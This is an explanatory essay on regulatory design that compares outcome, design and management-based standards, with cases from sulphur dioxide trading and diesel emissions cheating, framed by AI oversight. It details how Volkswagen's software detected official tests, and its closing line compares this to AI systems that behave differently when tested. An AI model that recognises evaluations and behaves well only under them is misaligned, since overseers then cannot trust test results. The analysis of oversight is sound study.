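# When outcome standards work better than design standards, and what this means for superhuman AI plans

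## The two conditions: measurable outcomes and known means

Regulation uses binding rules, usually set by governments, to change how firms and people behave when pursuing their private interests would leave others with too much pollution, danger or loss. A regulator can state the result it wants and leave the method open, or it can prescribe the method. Rules that state only the result are very old. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) notes that the Code of Hammurabi required builders to make the walls of a house solid and a ship tight.

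Two conditions largely determine whether a rule about results or a rule about methods can work. A rule about results needs the *measurement condition*, which holds when the overseer (the regulator or other person who sets the standard or approves the plan) can measure the outcome that matters, or a well-correlated quantity that stands in for it (a proxy), accurately and at acceptable cost. A rule about methods needs the *means condition*, which holds when the overseer knows which methods are safe and effective for the cases the rule covers. Both conditions come from the study of factories, vehicles and food, but the reasoning extends to any overseer who knows less than the party they oversee, including a person who must approve a plan made by an AI system more capable than they are.

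### One problem, three rules

Suppose that a city wants tenants to stay warm in winter and decides to put a duty on landlords.

A housing rule could require every living room to reach 18 °C on a cold day. A landlord may then replace the boiler, insulate the walls, seal the windows or do anything else that works. This is an *outcome standard*, a rule that states the required result and leaves the method to the regulated party. Most of the literature calls it a performance standard.

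The city could instead require a new boiler of a stated output in every flat. This is a *design standard*, a rule that states the equipment, method or practice to be used. It is also called a prescriptive, specification or technology-based standard. An inspector only has to check that the flat has the right boiler and that it works, whatever the temperature of the room.

The city could instead require each landlord to survey every flat for causes of cold, write a plan to deal with them, and carry it out, without specifying a temperature or a boiler. This is a *management-based rule*, which requires the regulated party to analyse its own hazards, plan how to control them and, usually, carry out the plan. These rules commonly list what a plan must contain, such as procedures for monitoring and for training staff. Some also require a regulator to approve the plan.

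*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) connects the three types to three stages of a firm's activity. A management-based rule applies when the firm plans, a design standard when it acts, and an outcome standard after its actions have affected other people. The purpose is the same at every stage, since regulators care about planning and equipment only because of those effects.

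Rules often combine design and outcome standards. Coglianese and Nash give the example of American rail regulators, who require passenger cars to have a design that absorbs part of the force of a crash, and also set how much force the cars must absorb in crash tests. A design standard may include an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it proves that the result is as good. Outcome standards also vary in precision. A railway might have to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or it might have to keep them at least three feet from the rails. The looser wording gives the railway more freedom, but it also gives the inspector more, which some firms dislike. An outcome standard can also be so strict that only one known technology meets it, which leaves firms with no real choice of method until someone invents another.

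### The National Academies grid

The names of these types cause a good deal of trouble, and a committee that advised the US government on rules for pipelines, offshore oil and similar industries tried to replace them with two questions. Its scheme appears in the chapter "Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design" of the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The first question is whether a rule requires a means or an end. The second is whether it addresses a single contributor to the problem or the whole problem, which the committee calls the micro and macro levels. Car safety rules mostly work at the micro level. Separate standards cover lighting, braking, stability and passenger protection, and each deals with one factor in road deaths. American fuel-economy rules work at the macro level because they set an average for a manufacturer's whole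 fleet and do not regulate weight, engine size or aerodynamics.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **One contributor to the problem (micro)** | Install a particular type of valve; build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel. *In the flats: fit a boiler of a stated output.* | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to certain levels; show that everyone can leave a building within a set time. *In the flats: heat the living room to 18 °C.* |
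| **The whole problem (macro)** | Analyse threats and risks; set up and run a safety management programme. *In the flats: survey each flat, then write and follow a plan.* | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident. *In the flats: pay damages if a tenant falls ill from cold.* |

Design standards belong in the upper left cell, management-based rules in the lower left, and most outcome standards in the upper right. The lower right cell holds general duties and legal liability. These look less like regulation because they prescribe nothing in advance, but they can still change behaviour. The committee gives the example of wet-floor signs, which building staff put out because their employer would have to pay if someone fell. Liability is weaker where the harm could be catastrophic, because managers may persuade themselves that an accident will never happen, and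 if one does, a bankrupt firm cannot pay for the damage.

The committee found the common labels "imprecise, inconsistent, or overlapping". On its grid, "performance-based regulation" appeared in two cells, once with limits on outputs and once with management-based rules. For example, the US Office of Pipeline Safety described its 2002 rule on pipeline integrity as "written using a performance-based approach", but the committee classes integrity management as macro-means, because operators must run a programme of analysis but are not bound to any particular level of safety. In its closing chapter, the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the committee suggests that the mislabelling arises because both kinds of rule leave firms free to choose their equipment. A management-based rule is still prescriptive in the ordinary sense, because firms must do the analysis and planning it requires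 and cannot substitute something else. Judging a claim that "performance-based" rules succeeded or failed somewhere therefore requires knowing what the rule obliged firms to do.

### Why regulators often prefer outcome standards

An outcome standard can achieve more than a design standard for less money. Suppose one cold flat has draughty windows, which cost £300 to seal, and another has a failing boiler, which costs £2,500 to replace. A rule that requires a new boiler in every flat costs £5,000 and may leave the draughty flat cold. A rule that requires 18 °C costs £2,800 and leaves both flats warm. Economists would call the boiler rule over-inclusive, because it requires spending that does little good, and under-inclusive, because it misses part of the problem. Coglianese and Lazer report both as standard criticisms of design standards.

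Outcome standards also adapt better to new technology, because a cheaper method is lawful as soon as it works. If the law instead requires a particular boiler, landlords gain nothing by looking for a better way to heat a room, and the rule goes out of date as heating technology improves. The regulator can amend the rule, but in the United States that ordinarily requires another rulemaking.

American policy has favoured outcome standards on these grounds for decades. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, says federal agencies "shall, to the extent feasible, specify performance objectives" and should not dictate how firms comply. His successor kept the order, and the National Academies committee described it as still in force in 2018. Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how agencies should analyse their rules, adds that "performance standards are generally preferred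 to design standards", citing flexibility and innovation.

The preference for outcome standards has limits even in theory. A uniform outcome standard holds firms with very different costs to the same level, so it too can require expensive effort for small gains. Tradable permits reduce this problem by letting a firm that can cut pollution cheaply do more than its share and sell the surplus, but the regulator must then measure every firm's pollution accurately enough to support a market. Design standards are also clear, an advantage that economists tend to overlook. An inspector can check many sites quickly against a list, and a small firm without engineers may prefer a plain instruction to a target it must work out how to meet.

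Most of the weight, in any case, rests on the words "to the extent feasible".

### Where the conditions come from

Coglianese and Lazer begin by imagining a government that can learn, monitor and enforce at no cost. The type of rule would then make no difference. The government could write an infinitely detailed design standard, with the right equipment for every site and an amendment for every new invention. It could also measure all harm exactly and tax it, or judge immediately whether each firm had planned well. Rule types have different effects only because finding things out is expensive, and each type requires the government to find out something different.

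For an outcome standard, the government must accurately measure something connected with the harm that prompted the rule, and that connection must hold once firms start aiming at the measure. The National Academies committee points out that manufacturers can satisfy American rules on child-resistant packaging with packages that many adults cannot open either. The test measures only part of what people want from a medicine bottle. Regulators may also be tempted to measure whatever is easy, which the committee compares to a drunk looking for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. Its example is chemical releases, which regulators can measure readily, although the risk they pose matters more and is harder to measure.

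A design standard requires the government to know what works. The committee writes that a prescriptive rule implies the regulator has "a good understanding of the specific hazard, means of mitigation", and of what the available technologies can do and how the regulated firms operate. Without that understanding, the regulator cannot be confident that the actions it prescribes will suit the firms or reduce the harm. Inspectors must also be able to see whether firms follow the method, but a boiler is usually easier to observe than its effect on a tenant's health.

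The two kinds of knowledge overlap. In the flats, a causal chain runs from the boiler to the room's temperature to the tenant's health. A regulator who requires a boiler has to know the whole chain, while one who requires 18 °C has to know that cold rooms make people ill, and at about what temperature, but doesn't need to understand heating engineering. So a regulator who sets an outcome standard doesn't need to understand what produces the measured outcome, but still has to understand how that outcome leads to harm. Coglianese and Nash note that a regulator needs to know how emissions affect health to set a good limit on them, and that this relationship is often poorly understood. A proxy far from the final harm is usually easier to measure, but using it requires more of this knowledge.

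Coglianese and Lazer show the two conditions in a figure. One axis is the government's cost of assessing a firm's outputs, or good proxies for them, and the other is how similar the regulated firms are.

| | Firms differ, or their technology changes quickly | Firms are alike and their technology is stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs are cheap to assess** | Outcome standard | Outcome standard or design standard |
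| **Outputs are costly to assess** | Management-based rule | Design standard |

Homogeneity, the second axis, is a fact about the firms, but it bears on the means condition because it affects how much the overseer must spend to learn which means work. If it costs a city *c* to find a reliable way to heat one type of flat, and its flats fall into *k* types, then a good set of design standards costs *k* × *c* to work out. A city of identical tower blocks pays *c* once, while a city of cottages, converted warehouses and towers pays it for each type, and pays again whenever heating technology changes. That is why Coglianese and Lazer count a sector as homogeneous only if most firms have similar operations at a given time and their technology tends to be stable over the years. What the regulator learns at one site then applies at other sites and in later years.

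Homogeneity is only a proxy for knowledge. A hundred identical plants may share a hazard that nobody understands, and a simple remedy may work for very different firms. The National Academies committee seems to have had this in mind when it described the conditions that favour a prescriptive rule as "the existence of a trusted control measure used by a homogeneous industry". Trust in the control measure needs some basis other than the firms' similarity.

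In the lower left cell, neither condition holds. The regulator cannot tell what harm a firm is doing or say what the firm should do instead. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules for this case because they assume that firms can generally work out how their own operations cause harm more easily than the government can. The rules compel firms to use that knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefit potential because a firm that knows how to reduce a hazard may not want to pay for it, and their model of a firm's incentive to plan addresses this problem. The recommendation also assumes that the regulator understands the general objective well enough to tell a serious plan from an empty one.

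### The same problem inside organisations

Managers have this problem with their own staff, and Ouchi (1979) presented a very similar grid in organisation theory a quarter of a century earlier, in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*. He reasoned that managers can control staff only by monitoring what they do or what results from it. The choice therefore depends on how well managers can measure outputs and how well they understand the way actions lead to results, which Ouchi called knowledge of the transformation process. He gave one example for each combination.

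In a factory that makes tin cans, managers understand the process perfectly. If the workers and machines all perform the right steps, the cans will be good, so managers can control behaviour without inspecting the cans. Nobody can write down the rules for successfully buying dresses for a fashion boutique, but the boutique can measure how much of a buyer's stock it had to mark down, how quickly the stock sold and what profit it made, so it controls the buyer by results.

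The Apollo moon programme met both conditions. Engineers could specify every step, and the result was unambiguous, since the capsule either came back or did not. Ouchi observed that the programme would still choose to control behaviour, with hundreds of ground controllers watching each step, because a single failure was unacceptable. Coglianese and Lazer's figure omits this qualification, which matters because even a perfectly measurable result is useless as a means of control if the overseer cannot accept a bad one.

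Ouchi's last example is the research laboratory of a large corporation. No set of rules leads scientists to discoveries, and although the company can eventually measure what a discovery was worth, that may take ten, twenty or even fifty years. Ouchi wrote that an organisation lacking both conditions relies on "ritual and ceremony", a form of control that he named the clan. A clan admits only people whose long professional schooling has taught them the right values, and it maintains those values through seminars, society meetings and publication in learned journals. Because the organisation cannot judge the work directly, it rewards people whose attitudes seem likely to lead to success, even when nobody can tell whether they are succeeding.

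Clan control works poorly when membership changes often or members come from different backgrounds. Evaluation inside a clan is subtle and slow, so a clan whose members lack strong commitment can go far off course before anyone corrects it. In Ouchi's summary, people who want to cooperate "must either be able to trust each other or to closely monitor each other". He also warned that where precise measurement is impossible, a control system built on measurements will probably reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior".

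Ouchi's grid and the regulatory one agree closely in three cells but differ in the fourth, where both conditions fail. Coglianese and Lazer's firm knows things that the regulator does not, so a rule requiring the firm to write a plan can make use of that knowledge. In Ouchi's laboratory, the scientists do not know which line of research will succeed, and requiring a plan would not tell them. Ouchi's answer is to choose the right people and form their values, which a regulator can do only to a limited degree, for instance through licences. When both conditions fail, it therefore matters a great deal whether somebody else has the missing knowledge and whether the overseer has reason to trust them with it.

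There is some evidence that managers behave as the grid implies. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees across five levels of hierarchy and found that managers supervise behaviour where people know how means lead to ends, because a superior can then give proper instructions. Managers used output control, however, because they needed to provide legitimate evidence of performance, and they can have that need whether or not the available numbers capture what matters.

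### Results measured and results predicted

So far the city has dealt with existing flats, where an inspector can measure the temperature. Now suppose a developer applies to build a new block under a rule that its living rooms must reach 18 °C in winter. The rooms do not exist yet, so the city must use drawings and a heat-loss calculation to decide whether to grant *prior approval*, which is permission given before an activity starts, when its results can only be predicted. The outcome standard is worded as before, but the city's evidence is now a prediction instead of a measurement.

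The workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarised illustrated this distinction with smokestacks and nuclear power stations. A continuous monitor in a smokestack records what a plant emits, but the safety of a nuclear power station is estimated by computer simulation, because regulators cannot wait for meltdowns to measure it. Many participants agreed that outcome standards work well when regulators can measure and verify actual performance, and that there is considerable uncertainty when they cannot. The National Academies committee lists both methods along with a third, which is to test a product under conditions similar to those of actual use. Test results are real measurements, but the regulator still has to assume that the product will behave in use as it did in the test.

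Participants gave several reasons why predictions are weaker evidence. Too many factors can contribute to a rare disaster for any model to cover every combination. A model of a burning building has to assume how people will respond to an alarm and set a temperature they can tolerate, which involves a value judgement. The building's use may later change, or the building may deteriorate, so that the original prediction no longer applies. Some participants defended probabilistic risk assessment, which identifies possible accidents and their causes and estimates how likely each accident is. They argued that it helps most where data are scarce, because a regulator has to decide under uncertainty with or without a formal method. Others replied that the method itself needs a lot of data.

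A more basic difficulty is that judging a prediction requires knowledge that an outcome standard was supposed to make unnecessary. An overseer can read a thermometer without understanding heating engineering. To judge a prediction of 18 °C, however, the city must know how boilers, walls and windows produce a temperature, or rely on somebody who does. This is the knowledge that the means condition requires. An outcome standard applied to predictions therefore loses much of its advantage, because the developer is still free to choose a method but the city now has to understand it. Workshop participants noticed that this can lead regulators who must approve a firm's simulation to prescribe in detail how the firm builds it, which brings back many of the drawbacks of design standards.

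Prediction is sometimes as good as measurement, however. Coglianese and Lazer count outputs as assessable when a regulator can project them accurately from inputs. In their example, a regulator can project a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, and so needs no detector in the chimney. The projection is accurate because the process is simple and well understood. Prediction can therefore replace measurement where the means condition already holds, but it is least reliable in new or complicated cases, where the overseer would most like to use it.

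Who makes the prediction matters too. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms present or interpret their models so that a proposal appears to perform well, although an impartial reader would find faults in the analysis. Firms can do this without being dishonest, because people tend to read evidence in their own favour. As models grow more complex, fewer people can follow them, and an agency may come to depend on outside experts or accept the firm's analysis too readily.

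Design standards also depend on predictions. When the city required a new boiler in every flat, it predicted just once, when it wrote the rule, that boilers would keep the tenants of every flat warm. Several workshop participants said that prescriptive rules can be a "fig leaf" over this uncertainty, because the level of safety they provide may be unknown and may never have been examined. An outcome standard at least requires someone to state the intended level.

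### How much evidence there is

The two conditions rest mainly on reasoning and individual cases. Several participants at the workshop believed that outcome standards were probably better than design standards in the vast majority of situations, but they and others conceded that there was little empirical evidence for this. Coglianese and Nash then looked for evidence by asking the participants, searching the academic literature, consulting colleagues and posting to an international mailing list on regulatory policy. They found no systematic empirical study of the effects of outcome standards relative to other types of rule.

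Fourteen years later, the evidence had hardly improved. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) called the reasons for supporting performance-based rules "largely theoretical and conjectural", despite almost universal praise for them. He gave examples of such rules working poorly, especially where regulators could not adequately define, measure or monitor performance. In 2018 the National Academies committee concluded that systematic research into which types of rule work for which problems "is lacking", and that claims about their advantages are too often anecdotal. More recent writing on rule design still describes research into how the different types perform in practice as future work.

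Inconsistent labels are part of the explanation. A study that groups emission limits with management programmes as "performance-based" rules can't reveal much about either, and Coglianese blames the lack of a clear taxonomy for some of the shortage of research. Rules of a single type also differ in how strict they are, how close the required result is to the regulator's real goal, and who has to prove compliance. And if regulators tend to choose outcome standards where measurement is easy, as they should according to the theory, comparing success rates would make those standards look better than they are. A fair test would compare different types of rule on similar problems, but regulators seldom apply them that way.

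## Power-station sulphur and diesel exhaust: outcomes measured always or only in a test

American air-pollution law comes close to such a comparison. Over twenty years Congress applied three rules to sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations. The last, which it passed in 1990, relied on monitors that run continuously in the stack. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also limited nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust, but checked that limit mainly in a laboratory. Instruments can measure both gases accurately. The sulphur programme cut emissions and saved money, though less than economists had forecast. The EPA twice accused diesel manufacturers of building engines that ran clean only during the test.

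### Three rules for sulphur dioxide

Coal contains sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when the coal burns. A power station can reduce these emissions mainly by buying coal with less sulphur or by installing a scrubber, a machine that removes most of the sulphur dioxide from the flue gas.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let utilities choose how to limit sulphur emissions. Plants built between 1971 and September 1977 could emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in their fuel, and they could meet that limit just by burning low-sulphur coal. Congress changed the law in 1977, and the rules for later plants "in effect required" scrubbers, according to *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017). The new rules were still written as emission limits, but they also required each plant to remove a large percentage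 of the sulphur from whatever coal it burned, so even a plant that bought low-sulphur coal needed a scrubber.

The 1977 limits were therefore, in effect, a design standard. Bennear and Coglianese's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, quotes the White House budget office, which considers it "misleading and inappropriate" to call such a limit a performance standard. Such a limit can still reduce pollution. Scrubbers work, so the means condition held for the 1977 rules. Their weakness was expense, because a plant beside a low-sulphur mine had to pay for a scrubber it hardly needed.

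In 1990 Congress turned to the many older plants that these standards did not cover. Its Acid Rain Program aimed to halve power-station emissions from their 1980 level. Each year the EPA gave each generating unit allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, one ton per allowance. Within state and local limits, a unit could emit any amount for which its owner held allowances. Owners could buy allowances, sell spare ones or save them for later years, but they could not use future years' allowances early. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 110 dirtiest plants. From 2000 the programme covered every unit above 25 megawatts, including about 1,100 that burned coal.

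Monitors in the stacks supplied the accurate measurements that a market in allowances needs. Power stations suit continuous monitoring because they release their sulphur dioxide through a fairly small number of large stacks. Bennear and Coglianese note that other emission limits can require continuous monitoring of hundreds of thousands of smokestacks and pipes.

The monitors' readings can also be checked against estimates made without them. Chan and colleagues estimated the emissions of 761 older coal units from the type of coal each burned and whether it had a scrubber. Their main model gave a total of 7.111 million tons a year, compared with 7.094 million from the monitors. The match was less close for individual units, but an owner who wanted to hide a lot of sulphur would probably still have had to falsify the fuel records as well as the monitor's readings.

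### What free choice saves and what trading adds

Unlike a scrubber rule, the 1990 programme let each plant choose how to cut its sulphur emissions and let plants trade emission allowances. An invented example shows the savings from each difference separately.

Suppose plants A and B must each cut 100 tons of sulphur dioxide. Scrubbing costs $500 a ton at both. Switching to low-sulphur coal costs $200 a ton at A, which is near the mines, and $600 a ton at B, which is far from them.

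| Rule | Plant A | Plant B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design standard:** both plants must scrub | 100 tons × $500 = $50,000 | 100 tons × $500 = $50,000 | $100,000 |
| **Uniform outcome standard:** each plant must cut 100 tons by any method | 100 tons × $200 = $20,000 | 100 tons × $500 = $50,000 | $70,000 |
| **Tradable outcome standard:** the two plants must cut 200 tons between them | 200 tons × $200 = $40,000 | No cuts | $40,000 |

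Letting each plant choose its method saves $30,000, all of it at A, because a scrubber was already the cheapest option for B. Trading saves a further $30,000 by letting A make B's cuts. B would pay A between $200 and $500 a ton for this. At $350, each plant is $15,000 better off than under the uniform standard. The payment doesn't change the total cost because it only passes from one plant to the other.

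The last row applies only if A can make all 200 tons of cuts by changing its coal. If A could cut only 150 tons this way, one of the plants would have to scrub the other 50, and the total cost would rise to $55,000.

Measuring a plant's emissions may cost more than checking that its scrubber is running. The uniform outcome standard beats the design standard here only if the difference is less than $15,000 per plant. For a gas that escaped through thousands of small leaks, the difference could easily be larger.

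### How much the sulphur programme saved

Economists have mostly measured the saving from trading. Chan and colleagues studied 2002, when the programme was in full operation and the EPA had not yet announced stricter rules. They modelled how the owners of the 761 units chose among 72 options, made up of 36 ways of buying coal, each with or without a scrubber. The model included the costs of delivered coal, scrubbers, allowances and adapting a boiler to low-sulphur coal.

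They then removed the allowance price from the model and gave every unit the same emission limit, which they adjusted until total emissions matched those under the programme. The limit was about 2.06 pounds per million Btu, and 204 units would have had to reduce their emissions to meet it, mostly by buying cleaner coal. Compliance would have cost about $200 million more that year, in 1995 dollars, so trading saved about 20% of compliance costs.

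Every plant in this imagined alternative could already choose its own method, so the $200 million corresponds to the second $30,000 in the example. It doesn't include any gain from letting plants choose.

Earlier studies used the same kind of comparison and gave much higher estimates of the benefits of trading. Chan and colleagues compared their estimate with those in two works from 2000, by Carlson and colleagues and by Ellerman and colleagues.

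| Estimate | Period | Yearly saving from trading, compared with a uniform outcome standard |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues, forecast | First phase | $250 million |
| Ellerman and colleagues, forecast | First phase | $360 million |
| Carlson and colleagues, from actual costs | 1995 and 1996 | Slightly below zero |
| Carlson and colleagues, forecast | Second phase | $784 million |
| Ellerman and colleagues, forecast | Second phase | $1.92 billion |
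| Chan and colleagues, from actual choices | 2002 | $200 million |

Part of the gap comes from timing. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that favours the programme, points out that plants cut more than they needed to in the early years. They could bank the allowances they saved. In 2002 the 761 units emitted 40% more than their allowances covered, and bought allowances for about two-thirds of the excess. The effective limit was therefore looser than the long-run one that Carlson and colleagues had assumed, and a looser limit leaves less to gain from trading. Chan and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound for this reason, and because a single year misses the value of banking. But they also held each unit's output fixed, which raises their figure because it probably overstates what a uniform standard would have cost the dirtiest units.

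The forecasts also assumed that firms would find the cheapest solution. Carlson and colleagues expected no new scrubbers after 1995, but 14 of the 761 units installed them. Chan and colleagues estimated that these scrubbers removed sulphur dioxide at a cost of $247 to $1,702 a ton, when an allowance cost about $160. They added $88 million to costs in 2002. Many of the owners were utilities with state-regulated prices, which could pass their compliance costs on to customers. This may have weakened their interest in saving money. An outcome standard allows firms to look for a cheaper method but doesn't ensure that they will use one.

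There is no comparable estimate of how much free choice saved, because few studies compare outcome standards with design standards. Bennear and Coglianese observed that researchers have studied taxes and tradable permits much more. The plants' behaviour in 2002 suggests that the saving was large. Only 80 of the 761 units had scrubbers, and about half of those dated from before 1988. Another 28% of the units complied by burning only low-sulphur western coal, and the rest blended coals or used extra allowances. The 14 late scrubbers give an idea of what scrubbers would have cost at other units. But a rule requiring scrubbers everywhere would also have removed far more sulphur, so its cost would not directly measure what free choice was worth.

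### A ton in the wrong place

The monitors measured tonnage accurately, but tonnage is only a proxy for harm. Congress had mainly wanted to protect lakes, soils and forests from acid rain. Later research found that sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that shorten people's lives, and that the health benefits of cutting it were large. A ton that drifts over a crowded region does much more of this damage than a ton released over empty country, but both required the same allowance.

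Chan and colleagues compared the actual 2002 emissions of all the units in the programme with a scenario in which no unit could use allowances from another. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases, but trading raised health damage by $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, and their model attributed 386 additional deaths to it. Units west of the Mississippi, where low-sulphur coal was cheap and fewer people lived nearby, had sold allowances to units in the more crowded east.

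The $200 million saving covers 761 units, while this $2.1 billion covers damage from every unit in the programme, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that trading did net harm. When Chan and colleagues compared the same 761 units under trading and under the uniform standard, damage was slightly lower with trading, by $170 million.

In the two-plant example, suppose a ton does $100 of harm near A and $500 near B. Trading still saves $30,000 in compliance costs, but it adds $40,000 of harm by moving 100 tons of pollution from A to B. Regulators could correct for this by making plants in crowded areas surrender more allowances per ton, and Chan and colleagues recommend that trading schemes take such differences in harm into account. To design that correction, regulators would need to know how much each plant emitted, which the stack monitors had recorded.

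### Truck engines in the 1990s

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, which help form harmful ozone near the ground. In the 1990s the EPA limited these emissions from heavy truck engines and let manufacturers decide how to meet the limit. A laboratory ran each type of engine at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, measured the exhaust and averaged the results.

By then computers controlled the engines. The EPA alleged that manufacturers had programmed them to keep emissions low at the speeds and torques used in the test, and to change the settings once a truck had been on the open road for some time. The new settings improved fuel economy and engine response but increased nitrogen oxide emissions. The agency sued the leading manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million, its largest enforcement settlement at the time. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of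 Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess nitrogen oxide emissions at more than a million tons and say they may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

The manufacturers never accepted the charge. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, defended them, complaining that the engines had met "precisely the EPA standards using EPA's tests", with electronic controls that the agency had approved. Such critics saw the lawsuit as a way to impose new limits without making a new rule. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms*, a legal scholar's reply, argues that the case enforced an existing law.

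The measurement condition failed whichever side was right. If the engines broke the law, the test had not detected it. If they complied, the law limited emissions at a dozen or so laboratory settings but did little to limit them on the motorway. In their longer study, *The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Nash argue that an outcome standard in practice requires firms to pass a test, and that the freedom to find cheaper ways to cut pollution also lets firms find ways to pass the test without cutting it.

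### How Volkswagen's software worked

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as clean, economical and pleasant to drive, but controlling their nitrogen oxide emissions made it hard to achieve all three. A commentary from AEI, another think tank, describes the two available technologies. Selective catalytic reduction sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, which requires a tank, a pump and regular refills. A nitrogen oxide trap stores the gas and burns extra fuel to clean itself, which reduces fuel economy and performance. Both systems therefore disadvantage the driver or the manufacturer whenever they work properly.

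The official test was easy for a computer to detect. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory while someone drives it through a fixed, published sequence of speeds, and its steering wheel hardly moves. The EPA's notice of violation listed steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the signals Volkswagen's software used. Carter Ledyard & Milburn, a law firm, quotes the agency's finding that these signals "precisely" tracked the federal test procedure. When the signals matched the test, the software switched the emission controls fully on. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software made the controls less effective in all normal driving.

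The cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted between 10 and 40 times as much on the road. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had similar software. The deception lasted nearly seven years and led to the departure of Volkswagen's chief executive and a $14.7 billion US judgment against the company.

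American rules already forbade "defeat devices" such as this software, and a 2007 European regulation defined and banned them except in specified circumstances (DefTerre 2016). Such a ban is a rule about means that supports a rule about results, and to enforce it the regulator has to know what is inside the engine's computer. In the United States, the EPA relied for this on the manufacturers themselves, who had to disclose and justify any device that reduced emission control in normal use, and Volkswagen did not disclose its software.

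A small research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, discovered the problem by paying a university researcher to measure the exhaust of two Volkswagen cars on ordinary roads instead of in the regulators' test. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Coglianese finds it "shocking" that regulators took so many years to notice, and that they did so only because of this project.

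Two cars were enough because they exceeded the limit throughout normal driving, so almost any measurement on the road would have caught them. Cheating that happened only some of the time would be harder to detect. Suppose an engine breaks the limit during a fraction *f* of its driving, and inspectors measure it at *n* random moments. The chance that at least one measurement detects the breach is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If the engine breaks the limit 5% of the time, two measurements have only about a 10% chance of detecting it, and inspectors need 59 to reach 95%.

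### Bad tests without cheating

Firms can also pass a poor test without cheating. *Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually* (Dawid, 2017) summarises research that found diesel cars and trucks in general emitted about 50% more nitrogen oxides than the tests permitted. The research linked the excess to 38,000 deaths a year and pointed to weaknesses in the tests. An engine tuned to do well at the test's speeds and temperatures may do badly at others, even if its software never checks whether it is being tested.

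American air bags failed in a similar way. The first safety standard used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and manufacturers designed bags that opened at a speed suited to that size. The bags protected many people, but they killed a number of children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Manufacturers didn't have to hide anything, because the test had never covered those passengers. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

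In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese distinguishes fraud from two other problems. In "teaching to the test", a firm obeys the letter of a standard at the expense of its purpose. In "tunnel vision", the regulator measures one goal and forgets another. School exams have led to both fraud and teaching to the test. Prosecutors in Atlanta charged about a dozen educators with cheating, and critics of high-stakes testing say that honest teachers also spend time on test technique that they could have spent on the subject. Child-resistant medicine bottles are a case of tunnel vision. Some people who struggled to open a bottle then left it open, which put children at greater risk of poisoning.

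The two problems need different remedies. Heavy penalties may deter fraud, but they would not have protected a child sitting in front of an air bag. For that, the regulator needed to test air bags in more of the situations in which people would use them. Adding situations to a published test doesn't stop fraud, though, because a manufacturer can program its software to recognise the new situations too.

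### Measurements that a firm cannot anticipate

The EPA responded to the Volkswagen scandal by making its tests less predictable. Within days of accusing the company, it told all manufacturers it would add checks designed to find defeat devices, as Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported. An EPA official later told Newsweek that random testing was the agency's biggest change since the scandal. The agency could test a car at any stage, including after its owner had driven it for some time. It did not want manufacturers to know exactly what it did, and the official said the tests "keep changing over time".

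No car from the 2017 model year had failed these tests when the official spoke. The new checks may have deterred cheating or missed it, and a regulator that sees only its own test results cannot easily tell which. Measurements by independent groups therefore remain useful even after the official test improves.

Since 2017, new car models in Europe have had to pass an emissions test on public roads, with portable instruments attached, as well as the laboratory test. The road test is much more realistic because it includes hills, traffic and weather that the laboratory leaves out. But it still lasts a limited time and follows published rules about the route and the driving, so surprise checks are still needed to catch software that can detect the test.

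American truck rules took longer to catch up. In *Truck Loopholes 101*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, Cooke (2022) argued that the limits then in force had partly failed because on-road emissions checks were weaker than the laboratory tests. He expected the EPA to tighten the procedures. Later trucks are still far cleaner than those of the 1990s. In *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack*, Cooke (2026) credits the rules that followed the first scandal with large reductions in both soot and nitrogen oxides. An imperfectly measured limit can still cut pollution substantially if enough of the improvement carries over to the road.

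A truck's emissions on the road also depend on its owner. An engine that uses urea solution stops controlling nitrogen oxides properly if the driver lets the tank run dry, and testing a new engine can't show whether that will happen. The EPA has therefore required "inducements", which limit a truck's power or speed until the driver refills the tank. This requirement is a small design standard inside an outcome standard, and it covers a period when nobody is measuring the exhaust. In July 2026 the agency proposed to amend it, along with the truck-engine rules for model year 2027. Eight environmental groups object to the proposal in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026).

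An outcome therefore counts as measurable only if the overseer measures it in the conditions that matter and in a way that the regulated party cannot anticipate. In the Volkswagen affair, the EPA tested the cars with an accurate instrument for nitrogen oxides, but only in conditions that Volkswagen could recognise. Good results in such tests are weak evidence of what happens the rest of the time, and the same problem arises with AI systems that behave differently when tested.

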